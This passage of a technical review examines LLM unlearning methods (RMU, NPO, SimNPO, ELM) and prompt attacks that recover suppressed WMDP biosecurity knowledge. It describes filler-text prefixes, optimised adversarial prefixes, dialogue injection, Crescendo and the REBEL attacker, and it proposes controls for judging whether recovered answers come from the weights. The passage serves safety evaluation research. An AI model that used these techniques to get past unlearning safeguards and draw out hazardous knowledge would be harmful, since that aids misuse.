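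RMU left every weight above layer 7 in Zephyr unchanged, so if knowledge survives, whatever blocks access to it would be early in the network. Later feed-forward layers could still hold the values that encode a fact, but the activations reaching them would no longer match their keys. Li and colleagues found that RMU worked by making activations larger, regardless of their direction, and they suggest that later layers process such large inputs poorly. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) derive that steering activations this way also lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which produces wrong or nonsensical answers.

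Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and close to a switch. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, its activations stay distorted for every later token. The answer to a multiple-choice question comes last, so putting harmless text before the question would not prevent the distortion.

### NPO and SimNPO: making answers unlikely

Gradient ascent, a simple way to unlearn, runs ordinary training backwards and changes the weights to make the forget set less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why it tends to wreck the model. The push against an answer doesn't shrink as the answer becomes unlikely, so the weights keep moving until the model writes gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, is direct preference optimisation with only the rejected answer:

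L = (2/β) · E_forget[ log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β) ]

where π_ref is the original model. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

W starts at 1. With β = 1, it drops to 0.02 once an answer is 100 times less likely than it was before unlearning, and further training then has almost no effect on that answer. With a smaller β, training keeps lowering the answer's probability for longer, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

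Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU with an extra loss term for the retain set. The model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, in the same sentence patterns as before. Of the methods they tried for forgetting 10% of the authors, only this one kept most of the model's general ability and produced a model that a statistical test could not clearly distinguish from a control never trained on those authors. The test used ordinary questions, and they left adversarial prompts to future work.

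Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that comparing each answer with the original model biases NPO. At the start of training, W is 1 for every answer, including answers that the original model barely knew. Their version, SimNPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

L = −(2/β) · E_forget[ log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π(y|x) − γ ) ]

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens and γ is an optional margin. For answers of equal length, training now suppresses an answer more strongly the more likely the model still is to give it.

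The NPO and SimNPO losses depend only on the model's output probabilities. Any change that makes the targeted answers less likely lowers the loss, so if the facts survive, the block could be at any layer. As with refusal training, a model can make a whole answer unlikely by changing its prediction for one early token.

### ELM: imitating a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, take a different approach called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). They use the model's own predictions to work out what a less knowledgeable model would write, and then train it to write that. In outline, the target probability of a token t is

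q(t) ∝ p(t) · [ p(t | novice) / p(t | expert) ]^η

where p(t) is the original prediction, the other two probabilities come from adding a prefix that presents the text as a novice's or an expert's, and η controls the strength. Suppose the model gives the correct technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague phrase 0.4. With the expert prefix these become 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice prefix 0.1 and 0.9. If η is 1, the target for the technical term is only 0.04. Other terms in the training loss preserve general knowledge and fluent writing.

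Gandikota and colleagues report that their unlearned models score near chance on WMDP, score high on general tests, and write more fluently about the erased topics than models trained with RMU. But a model could reach the target while keeping the expert's facts, by learning to recognise the topic and then predict as a novice would. The suppression would then happen between recognising the topic and choosing the next word, so a prompt that interfered with that recognition might recover the facts.

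### Early attacks

By the end of 2024, researchers had evidence that prompts could get around unlearning. Doshi and Stickland tested unlearned models using only their inputs and outputs. They found that prompting or fine-tuning on unrelated data could reverse unlearning, according to a summary by Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, also from 2024, reported that human attackers had recovered dual-use biosecurity knowledge from unlearned models in multi-turn conversations. Human attackers can adapt to each reply, but they may also introduce their own knowledge. A fixed set of rewordings makes methods easier to compare.

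### Eight methods and many rewordings

Jang and colleagues tested such a set in June 2025. They collected models from the Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 families that had been unlearned with eight methods, and asked them the WMDP-Bio questions in many forms. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to rewrite the questions as conversations or poems, remove technical terms, replace up to three terms with variables such as X and Y, and translate the questions into languages from French to Bengali. In other versions, they left the question unchanged and put filler text before it, using whimsical English sentences, lorem ipsum or a similar Hindi passage.

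Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after ELM. Adding the Hindi filler, a page of irrelevant text, raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The filler contained no biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. A crude rule for choosing among the options is also an unlikely explanation, since always picking the longest one would score only 46%. Giving the same filler to a never-trained control would have been a more direct check.

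The Hindi filler worked on every ELM model that Jang and colleagues tried. This table gives the results of a separate run with the usual WMDP scoring:

| Model after ELM | Original question | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
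| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another ELM version | 32.5% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 54.7% |

Nobody has established why Hindi filler works so well. Translating the questions into Hindi left the Zephyr model at 29%, so the language alone isn't enough. The comparison is imperfect because the published tables cover only unlearned models, and the original Zephyr may also be worse at biology in Hindi. English filler helped a little in every case, which suggests that ELM's block weakens when other text comes first, especially when that text is very different from English biology. Jang and colleagues speculate that the way Hindi breaks into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

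None of the other methods showed anything similar. Most of them appear in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Original question | Hindi filler | Best of ten rewordings | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0% | 27.7% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
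| Representation Rerouting | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| PullBack & proJect | 32.3% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| Gradient Difference | 27.4% | 24.8% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 37.2% |

Rises of two or three points mean little, because there were ten rewordings and each score is uncertain by more than a point. The scores in the last column are even less precise because they come from tinyMMLU, which has only 100 questions. Jang and colleagues nonetheless judge that the adversarially trained RMU, TAR, Gradient Difference and RepNoise all weakened the model in general, which may explain part of their resistance.

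Removing the technical terms is the most interesting rewording for RMU, because RMU models react so strongly to keywords. It raised this Llama model's score by 2.5 points but did not raise Zephyr's. The test may not have been fair, though, because the instruction to Haiku covered only the question. Technical terms may have remained in the four answer options, where they could still trigger the suppression.

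### Formats, letter probabilities and probes

Jang and colleagues measured each model's knowledge in three ways. For the output score, the model's next token had to be exactly A, B, C or D. The logit score was the usual WMDP score, which depends only on which of the four letters is most probable. They also trained linear probes to identify the right option from the activations at each layer.

The RMU version of Zephyr gave its answer in the requested format for only about 40% of the original questions, or 36.9% in the detailed results. ELM did so for at least 90%. Among RMU's well-formed answers, 39% were correct. On the remaining questions, the most probable letter was correct 25% of the time, so the overall logit score was

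0.369 × 38.9% + 0.631 × 25.2% ≈ 30.2%

Jang and colleagues take the 39% as support for Doshi and Stickland's hypothesis that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge at the output. Another explanation fits at least as well. RMU may have barely affected the model on some questions, so that it could still answer them and follow the format, and disrupted it so badly on the others that it could do neither. On the questions where the model failed to follow the format, its letter probabilities did not beat chance, though they should have if it knew the answers and failed only to express them as letters.

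Formatting can also make a rewording look more successful than it was. In one of the Hindi translations, RMU's share of well-formed answers rose from 36.9% to 51.6%. If malformed replies count as wrong, its score rose from 14.3% to 17.6%, even though accuracy among the well-formed answers fell from 38.7% to 34.1%. Jang and colleagues conclude that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge probably reflect formatting. Their ELM result doesn't have this problem, because the output and logit scores rose together.

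After RMU, probing revealed nothing useful at any layer, which agrees with what Li and colleagues had found by training probes on half the questions and testing them on the other half. After ELM, the Hindi filler raised probe accuracy along with the other two scores. So the filler let information about the answer form inside the network, rather than only helping the model turn an answer it had already computed into a letter.

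The ELM result also limits what anyone can infer from a failed probe. The model's weights were the same with and without the filler, so when the probe did poorly on the plain question, the weights still held the information but the question hadn't brought it into the activations. RMU's flat readings could have the same cause.

### Similar scores, different recoveries

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) introduced WMDP++, which extends WMDP with stronger attacks and checks for damage to nearby knowledge. Its main attack score is the best result from three methods. One is an optimised prefix. Another, dialogue injection, puts the question after an invented conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to comply. The third, Crescendo, leads towards the topic over four scripted turns and asks the question in the fifth.

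To test nearby knowledge, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in each field, on the same subjects as the hazardous ones. The table shows the biology results for Llama-3-8B. OrthoGrad, the method in the last row, adjusts each unlearning step so that it doesn't interfere with a small retain set.

| Method | Plain question | Best attack | Safe neighbouring questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
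| None | 69.1% | – | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 53.8% |

RMU and SimNPO scored 25.0% and 26.1% on the ordinary WMDP questions, so an evaluator who used only that score would have considered them equally good. Under attack, however, SimNPO regained 79% of what it had lost, while RMU regained 7%.

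Taking the best of several attacks biases the score upwards. If a model were guessing and each attack scored 25% give or take 1.2 points, the best of three would average about 26%. This bias is far too small to explain SimNPO's 60.1%, but it could account for a third of RMU's rise. The search also tuned each prefix on WMDP questions that the original model got right and the unlearned model got wrong. Diamant and colleagues then scored the prefix on the full set, including those questions.

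The optimised prefix produced every best score in the table. The dialogue attacks left all five Llama models between 24.7% and 25.9%. Finding the prefix requires the unlearned model's weights and the original model's activations. Someone who has the original model could ask it the question directly, so the prefix is more useful as a test of what the weights contain than as a realistic threat.

The SimNPO model scored exactly 24.67% (314 of 1,273 questions) under both dialogue attacks and in three tests that put example questions and answers before the real question. Random guessing would give varying scores, so the model was probably choosing the same letter for nearly every question. Yet the same weights scored 60.1% with the prefix. A model can therefore score at chance because it keeps repeating one answer, even when it retains much of the knowledge being tested.

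### Context that unlocks ELM

The tests with example questions were separate from the best-attack score. Some of the examples came from WMDP, so a model might have learned something about hazardous biology from the prompt. For most models the examples didn't help, and they often lowered the score. The exception was the ELM version of Zephyr, which started at 26.6%. Its score rose to 39.7% with WMDP examples, 47.1% with safe neighbouring questions, and 55.8% with high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for these gains, because the examples closest to the hazardous material helped least.

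Jang and colleagues had found that five WMDP examples were ineffective on ELM. The number of examples may explain part of the difference, since ELM scores in Diamant and colleagues' tests generally improved as they added more examples, before dropping slightly at the end.

Conversational attacks also raised the Zephyr ELM model's score. Dialogue injection raised it to 45.8% and Crescendo to 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for the optimised prefix. These attacks are designed to overcome refusals, but an unlearned model that answers with a letter isn't refusing, so they may have worked for the same reason as the Hindi filler, by putting other text before the question. Neither attack worked on the ELM version of Llama-3-8B, so adding text before the question isn't always enough.

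### Is RMU empty or broken?

RMU may resist recovery because it removed more knowledge than the other methods, or because it broke the model's handling of a whole area of biology. In the second case, the model would give no sensible answer to any question in that area, even if its weights still contained the knowledge.

The results on the safe questions support the second reading. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B fell from 100% to 26% on them, which is chance level, even though RMU wasn't meant to remove this knowledge. With a hundred questions, that fall is too large to be luck. Li and colleagues had found smaller drops of the same kind on the virology questions in MMLU, where RMU lowered Zephyr's score from 52.4% to 25.9% and Yi-34B's from 57.2% to 22.3%.

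No human expert checked the biology questions, and a model that scored 75% on school and college biology got all of them right, which suggests that they were easy or contained cues. But easy questions make the collapse after unlearning more striking, because the model could no longer use even the cues.

The damage went further in cybersecurity. Diamant and colleagues' RMU version of Llama-3-8B scored 26.6% on hazardous questions both before and under attack, but it scored only 23.0% on MMLU, where the original scored 60.1%. The model could hardly answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, so we can't infer anything about its hacking knowledge in particular from its resistance to the attack. Diamant and colleagues had tuned RMU for Llama themselves. The published Zephyr version lost only about one point on MMLU, but it still lost 51 points on the safe biology questions.

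Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this more directly in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They replaced one of the wrong options in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 19% in the RMU version of Zephyr, relative to the original model. The model still had the facts needed for those questions, since it could use them when the term was absent. Such terms are hard to avoid in a question about viruses, which would explain why rewording achieves so little.

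Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. They compare it to planting a backdoor, with terms from the forget set as triggers. Their experiment shows that a trigger exists, but not that the hazardous facts survive, because a model could acquire the trigger and lose the facts as well.

Collateral damage also can't explain the whole difference between methods. In Dang and colleagues' test, NPO and SimNPO models lost between 28% and 51% of their accuracy, more than RMU did. SimNPO's score on the safe biology questions fell to 29%, nearly as low as RMU's 26%, yet the prefix still recovered most of SimNPO's hazardous knowledge. So a model can perform badly on ordinary prompts and still reveal suppressed knowledge when given the right one. RMU may differ because of where the damage occurs. It garbles the activations by layer 7, and a prompt then has to repair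 them before the later layers can use them.

Unlearning can suppress safe knowledge without destroying it. The ELM version of Zephyr scored 28% on the neighbouring biology questions, which looks as bad as RMU. When the prompt first gave a series of similar questions with their answers, it scored 93%, while both RMU models scored only 25% with the same treatment. Evaluators therefore need to try recovering neighbouring knowledge too before concluding from a low score that the training destroyed it.

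Other evidence suggests that much of the knowledge survives RMU. When Diamant and colleagues used Łucki and colleagues' prefix search on their own Zephyr RMU model, its score rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%. The same kind of search had recovered most of the lost answers from Łucki and colleagues' RMU model, so the figure in WMDP++ is probably low more because the search failed than because RMU removed the facts.

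## Whether the answer came from the model or from the prompt

The largest recoveries from RMU and SimNPO came from optimised prefixes, whose contents are harder to check than those of any other kind of prompt. A reader can confirm that a page of Hindi filler contains no biology, but can't tell whether a hundred machine-chosen tokens that look like nonsense carry information about the answers. Feng and colleagues argue that such tokens might, which is the most serious objection to prompt-only recovery as a test.

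### How much a prefix can hold

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so the answer to a four-choice question takes 2 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Zephyr's, takes about 15. Feng and colleagues use these figures to compare what a 100-token prefix can hold with what a model needs to score 55% on WMDP-Bio:

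prefix: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The first number is larger, so the prefix could contain every answer the model got right. Feng and colleagues conclude that the result can't show whether the prompt reactivated knowledge or supplied it.

The second figure is too high, because it charges 2 bits for every correct answer, including those that a guesser would get right. By the same formula, blind guessing would need 650 bits to score 25%, when in fact it needs none. A better measure is the mutual information between the model's answers and the right ones. If the accuracy is p and the errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, each question accounts for

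I(p) = 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) · log₂ 3

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This gives 0 bits at 25% accuracy and 2 bits at 100%. At 55% it gives 2 − 0.993 − 0.713 ≈ 0.29 bits, or roughly 380 bits over 1,300 questions. That figure is this reference's own calculation and doesn't appear in Feng and colleagues' paper. It makes their objection stronger, since 380 bits would fit into about 26 tokens and the prefix had nearly four times the room it needed.

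### What went into the search

Even if the prefix has room for the answers, it contains them only if the search put them there. Whether the search could do that depends on how Łucki and colleagues found the prefix.

They started from GCG, a standard method that improves an adversarial string by swapping its tokens, and that earlier tests had found ineffective against RMU. They chose six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. For each one, the original model wrote a continuation. Its first ten tokens became the target, and the search looked for a prefix that made the unlearned model likely to produce them. The next 25 tokens served to compare the insides of the two models, through a second term in the loss:

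L = (1 / nm) · Σₗ Σᵢ ‖aₗ(tᵢ) − oₗ(tᵢ)‖²

Here aₗ(tᵢ) and oₗ(tᵢ) are the activations of the unlearned and original models at layer l and token tᵢ. The number of tokens is n, and the number of layers compared is m. Both models read the same prefix and question. A low value means that the prefix makes the unlearned model process the text much as the original does.

For RMU, Łucki and colleagues compared layers 5 to 7, which RMU had changed. They included the question in the comparison and gave early tokens up to twice the weight of late ones, because the distortion persists once it has begun. They put the string before the question so that it could act before the model reached any hazardous term. To make the search easier, they first optimised a prefix on a simple prompt, then used it as the starting point for harder ones. They required at least 100 tokens, so 1,500 bits is, if anything, an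 underestimate of the capacity.

The search's only sources of information were therefore the six questions, the unlearned model and the original model. Each question has four choices, so the six answers amount to 12 bits, and the questions make up only 0.5% of the test. Anything the search found in the unlearned model was already in that model's weights, so using it counts as recovery.

That leaves the original model as a possible source of the answers, since it could answer many of the other 1,267 questions correctly. But the search compared the two models on only six questions. The original model's activations on those six can show how a working model processes a biology question, but it's hard to see how they would reveal the answers to questions that weren't in the search. Choosing a prefix by its test score could also add some information about the answers. Łucki and colleagues analysed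 24 prefixes for RMU with varying scores, and picking the best of 24 adds at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. It is therefore very unlikely that the prefix encoded hundreds of answers.

The prefix could still have carried a rule, such as choosing the longest option, which takes only a few bits to express. Counting bits can't rule this out, and such a rule would also improve the model's answers to questions that weren't used in the search. Choosing the longest option would not by itself match the RMU model's score with the prefix, but some combination of rules might do better.

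Another attack by Łucki and colleagues is harder to explain in either of these ways. They inserted stray characters and spaces into the WMDP questions, breaking up words wherever the activations at layer 7 pointed strongly along a direction associated with unlearning. The procedure didn't use the answers. At one setting, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions. The alterations also raised the score of an RMU version of a different model, Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%. Inserting characters at regular intervals, regardless of the activations, made little difference. The alterations may have lowered the original model's score too, so the 2.2-point gap doesn't show that the RMU model recovered the original's full score on the unaltered questions. Still, the attack supplied almost no information about biology, and the RMU model could do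 most of what the original model could do with the altered questions.

### A prefix tuned on a model that had seen the test

Feng and colleagues support their objection with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not undergone unlearning. They fine-tuned a copy on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. With this prefix, the original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

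They take this as evidence that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. But the search used only seven questions, and the gain was about 177 more correct answers. The prefix could have supplied the other 170 or so only if the copy's behaviour on those seven questions revealed its answers to the rest.

The prefix could more plausibly have conveyed a shortcut. A model trained hard on a test can memorise its answers and also learn patterns in it, such as the length of the correct options. Seven questions might be enough to convey such a pattern. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach something similar. Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, got better at multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors after training on questions about others.

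The ordinary model's score of 39.9% may also understate its knowledge. Small models often handle test formats badly, and a prefix that improved this would raise the score without adding any knowledge of biology. Feng and colleagues could have separated these explanations by tuning a second prefix on a copy of the model that had never been exposed to the test, but they don't report doing so.

The experiment weakens the case for prompt-only recovery even if the prefix carried no answers, because it shows that a prefix can add 14 points to the score of a model that never went through unlearning. Łucki and colleagues' prefix added 24 points to the RMU model's score. If a control model that had never learned any biology also gained 14, more than half of the apparent recovery would disappear. The ordinary Llama result can't establish whether that would happen, because that model had learned some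 biology in pretraining.

### Prompts too short to hold the answer

One way to deal with the objection is to use a prompt that is too short to contain the answer. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) turns this idea into a measure of memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio. For a text y and a model M it is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where the bars count tokens and x* is the shortest prompt that makes M produce exactly y when it always chooses its most likely next token.

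Suppose a 4-token prompt makes a model write a particular 20-token sentence, five times as long as the prompt. At 15 bits a token, the prompt can hold 60 bits, but specifying an arbitrary 20-token string takes 300, so the model must have supplied the other 240.

However, it might have done so from its general knowledge of English. A model that has never seen the sentence might give its tokens a typical probability of 1/16. An ideal code based on its predictions would then need 4 bits a token, or 80 bits for the sentence, a compression ratio of 300/80 = 3.75. The 4-token prompt has a higher ratio, 5, so it is evidence that the first model had memorised the sentence. An 8-token prompt would still be much shorter than the sentence, but its ratio of 2.5 would not be evidence of memorisation. The paper therefore allows a different threshold for each text. It suggests taking the threshold from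 an ordinary compression program such as GZIP, or from a language model known never to have trained on the text, which amounts to a never-trained control.

A ratio above a suitable threshold is strong evidence that the text is in the weights. A low ratio is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the search for x* may have missed a shorter prompt, and a model can know a fact without being able to reproduce one exact sentence about it. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio as a high bar: if a text still counts as memorised, unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive. In one failure they cite, the ratio for Harry Potter material was the same after an attempt to unlearn it.

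They also applied the ratio to WMDP-Bio. They put the question in the prompt and counted the extra tokens needed to make Zephyr write out the correct option. The median ratio was 2.5 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. For a five-token answer, that means two extra tokens for the original model and four after RMU. On chemistry questions, which the RMU model had not unlearned, the median was 1.67 both before and after RMU.

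So RMU made the hazardous answers in particular harder to extract. But four extra tokens can hold 60 bits, which may be plenty for a short answer when the question has narrowed the possibilities. These ratios can be used to compare models, but they don't show that the answers came from the weights.

### When the attacker knows the answer

Łucki and colleagues' search used the answers to six questions, whereas the attacker in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) has the answer to every question it asks. The attacker, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrites each question to draw the forgotten answer out of an unlearned model, using the original question, the forgotten answer, an earlier attempt and that attempt's score.

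In the first round it writes 1,500 versions of the question. The 20 with the best scores go forward, and it writes 80 variations on each of them. Three smaller rounds follow, so the maximum number of prompts for one question is

1,500 + 20 × 80 + 12 × 50 + 8 × 40 + 5 × 40 = 4,220

The search stops at the first success. For WMDP, this is the first prompt for which the model gives the right letter the highest probability of the four.

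Rybak and colleagues tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 WMDP-Bio questions. For comparison, they sampled random answers up to 1,000 times per question, without improving the prompt between samples, and counted a question as a success if any sample was right. Two of the methods in the table, IDKNLL and IDKDPO, train a model to say that it doesn't know. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions, but with lower scores for the tokens it is meant to forget.

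| Unlearning method | Plain question | Any of 10 samples | Any of 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32% | 50% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 33% | 51% | 85% |
| IDKDPO | 28% | 31% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 32% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| Gradient Difference | 21% | 23% | 24% | 31% |

Under this way of scoring, more attempts raise the score even when the model is guessing, so the 93% may not reflect an almost complete recovery. A model that guesses at random, independently each time, gets a four-choice question right at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ. With ten attempts that is 94%, which is higher than any result in the table.

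The unlearned models were not guessing in this way, since none of them got above 50% with ten samples. On a given question, each one strongly favoured certain letters. An ignorant model's score under REBEL therefore depends on how easily new wording changes its choice, and nobody can work that out from the number of options. Even if each prompt had only an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right letter, at least one of 4,220 prompts would produce it 98.5% of the time.

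The attacker's prompt can also give away the answer. The choice of one prompt from 4,220 could convey 12 bits, and a four-choice answer needs only 2. The wording can convey more. The instructions for TOFU forbid the attacker to include the true answer. The printed instructions for WMDP do not, and they encourage it to argue against the strongest wrong option and to add keywords unique to the correct one. In one of the printed WMDP examples, the rewritten question includes the words "definitively and without exception", which could push test-takers towards certain options whatever they know. In another, the new question is about a different effect from the original, so choosing the same letter needn't show that the model can answer the original question.

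The TOFU examples have similar problems. One hidden fact is that the novelist Rajeev Majumdar usually sets his books in South Asia. Given a REBEL prompt about where a fictional universe based on his novels would be set, the model chose a South Asian country. A model with no information about Majumdar might well have given the same answer based on his name. In another case, the successful prompt mentioned the author's childhood in Karachi, which was the key part of the hidden answer. The model did retain this knowledge, since its answer to the plain question had already included Karachi, but the automated judge failed to count it. The recorded success doesn't show that the prompt contained the answer or that the model had already given it without that prompt.

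An attacker who has the answer can hint at it in the prompt, so a model that has truly forgotten something might still produce it reliably. Rybak and colleagues' argument that no attacker should be able to reliably recover truly forgotten knowledge through prompts alone therefore doesn't hold in this case. Testing the same kind of prompts on a model never trained on the material would have shown how often they succeed when there is no knowledge to recover. The paper includes no such control in its main experiments or appendices, even for TOFU.

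The differences between the methods are still informative. All six models faced the same attacker, with the same answers and the same limit on attempts. If luck and hints had worked equally well on every model, the scores would have been similar, but they range from 31% to 93%. The models must therefore differ in some way, and an obvious possibility is that some retained more knowledge than others.

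Another factor is how strongly each model favors one answer letter. Diamant and colleagues' SimNPO model seemed to keep choosing the same letter even though it retained much of the knowledge. If Rybak and colleagues' SimNPO model behaves similarly, its 33% may mostly reflect how hard it was to change its answers. On TOFU, where answers are open-ended, the order was reversed, and REBEL succeeded on 60% of questions with SimNPO and 36% with NPO. A model could score high under REBEL without the knowledge if prompts easily change its answers, or score low despite having the knowledge if they don't.

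### Prompts that supply neighbouring facts

A prompt can also give a model facts close to the one it's supposed to have forgotten. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, tested this with a never-trained control, which is rare in tests of prompt attacks. They used the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, which covers two authors. One attack put two other questions and answers about the same author before the target question. In the other, the user stated two facts about the author, the assistant thanked them, and the user asked the target question.

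The table shows how much each model's reply overlapped with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. ULD and EASE leave the main model's weights unchanged and subtract a helper model's predictions from the main model's as it writes. EASE, Cong and colleagues' own method, also uses a second helper to restore nearby knowledge.

| Model | Two questions and answers first | Two facts in conversation first |
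|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Never-trained control | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| ULD | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

Gradient Difference scored 0.439 under the first attack, barely above the control's 0.411, and no higher than the control under the second. The control had never seen the authors, but a fluent reply tends to share words with the correct one. With only 40 questions, neither result is good evidence that knowledge survived. Without the control, Gradient Difference would look like a clear failure, because 0.439 is 86% of the original model's score. The evidence is clearer for SimNPO, which exceeded the control under both attacks and on a separate count of matching four-word sequences.

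Cong and colleagues conclude that the short conversation fully undid SimNPO, because SimNPO's score after it was higher than the original model's. Their results on plain questions cast doubt on this. With Llama-3.2-1B, the original model scored 0.87 on those questions, SimNPO 0.63 and the control 0.41. They don't say which model they used for the attacks. If it was the same one, the neighbouring facts barely changed the control's score but lowered those of the original model and SimNPO. SimNPO would then have passed the original model only because the original's score fell further, and the attack would have recovered less than asking the question directly.

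NPO, ULD and EASE scored well below the control. Cong and colleagues treat the lowest overlap as the best result, but a model that had never learned about these authors would score about 0.41. Lower scores suggest that something is steering the model away from the correct answer. This is certain for EASE, which has the lowest score in the table. It doesn't alter the original model's weights, so the model still contains everything it was supposed to forget.

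### Teaching a model what it has forgotten

In Cong and colleagues' test, the control learned very little from two facts, but it could learn a lot from better-chosen ones. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this is a basic limit on unlearning. Language models can learn from their prompt, so a user can reintroduce forgotten knowledge there, and the model will behave as if it had never lost it. This applies even to exact unlearning, where the model is the same as one trained without the forget set.

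Take the novelist Oriel Tambrandt, the invented example from earlier, whose father repaired church organs. Suppose she never appeared in a model's training data. A tester tells the model that her father travelled from cathedral to cathedral with a van full of pipes and bellows, then asks what he did for a living. The model will probably answer correctly using only what it learned about organs. Searching the prompt for the words "organ repairer" wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prompt doesn't contain them.

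If the model works out an answer from clues in the prompt, a test of what the weights hold gives a false positive. The answer is still a failure for a developer trying to keep certain content out of a product, and *UnUnlearning* concludes that such developers will need to filter content as well as unlearn it. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to limit what a model does. The risk of misuse depends on how much the user must already know to write the clues. Someone who must know nearly everything gains little, while someone who can combine a few public facts with the model's general knowledge may gain a great deal.

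### Controls that would repair the inference

The most direct fix is to run the same attack on a never-trained control. The tester should try the finished prompt on the control and also run a fresh search against it, with the same questions, the same original model to imitate and the same number of attempts. The fresh search is needed because an optimised prefix could act as a code that affects only the model it was tuned on. If the search can inject answers or shortcuts, the control's score will rise too.

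The original model should receive the attack as well, since some prompts help or hinder any model. The share of the knowledge recovered is then

R = (A_U − A_C) / (A_O − A_C)

where A_U, A_C and A_O are the scores of the unlearned model, the control and the original model under attack. For Cong and colleagues' first attack, R is 0.77 for SimNPO and 0.29 for Gradient Difference. Reporting the plain-question scores alongside would reveal cases where R is high only because the attack damaged the original model.

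Such a control takes little compute to make for TOFU, but for WMDP it requires pretraining a model without the hazardous material, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and few groups can afford that.

With less work, a tester could check attackers like REBEL by repeating the search with a wrong option labelled as the hidden answer. If the attacker "recovers" wrong answers about as often as right ones, its success rate measures how easily it can steer the model to a given answer. If right answers come out far more often, the model must be contributing something, though that could be a shortcut for choosing among the options rather than the suppressed knowledge.

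Testers can also limit what the attacker knows. They can search for a prompt on one set of questions and score it on a second set that shares no facts with the first, as Deeb and Roger do for fine-tuning, and they can fix the prompt before looking at any test scores. If they allow several attempts at a question, they can score only one final answer, chosen for example by majority vote, so that nobody uses the answer key to pick out a lucky guess.

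Finally, Feng and colleagues ask testers to declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. The formula for I(p) shows what such a limit means for a single prefix used on all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions. The right-hand column below, again calculated for this reference, gives the highest score that a model with no relevant knowledge could reach if the prefix were a perfect code for the answers.

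| Prefix length | Capacity | Highest score from encoded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 75 bits | 38% |
| 10 tokens | 150 bits | 44% |
| 25 tokens | 374 bits | 55% |
| 100 tokens | 1,497 bits | 86% |

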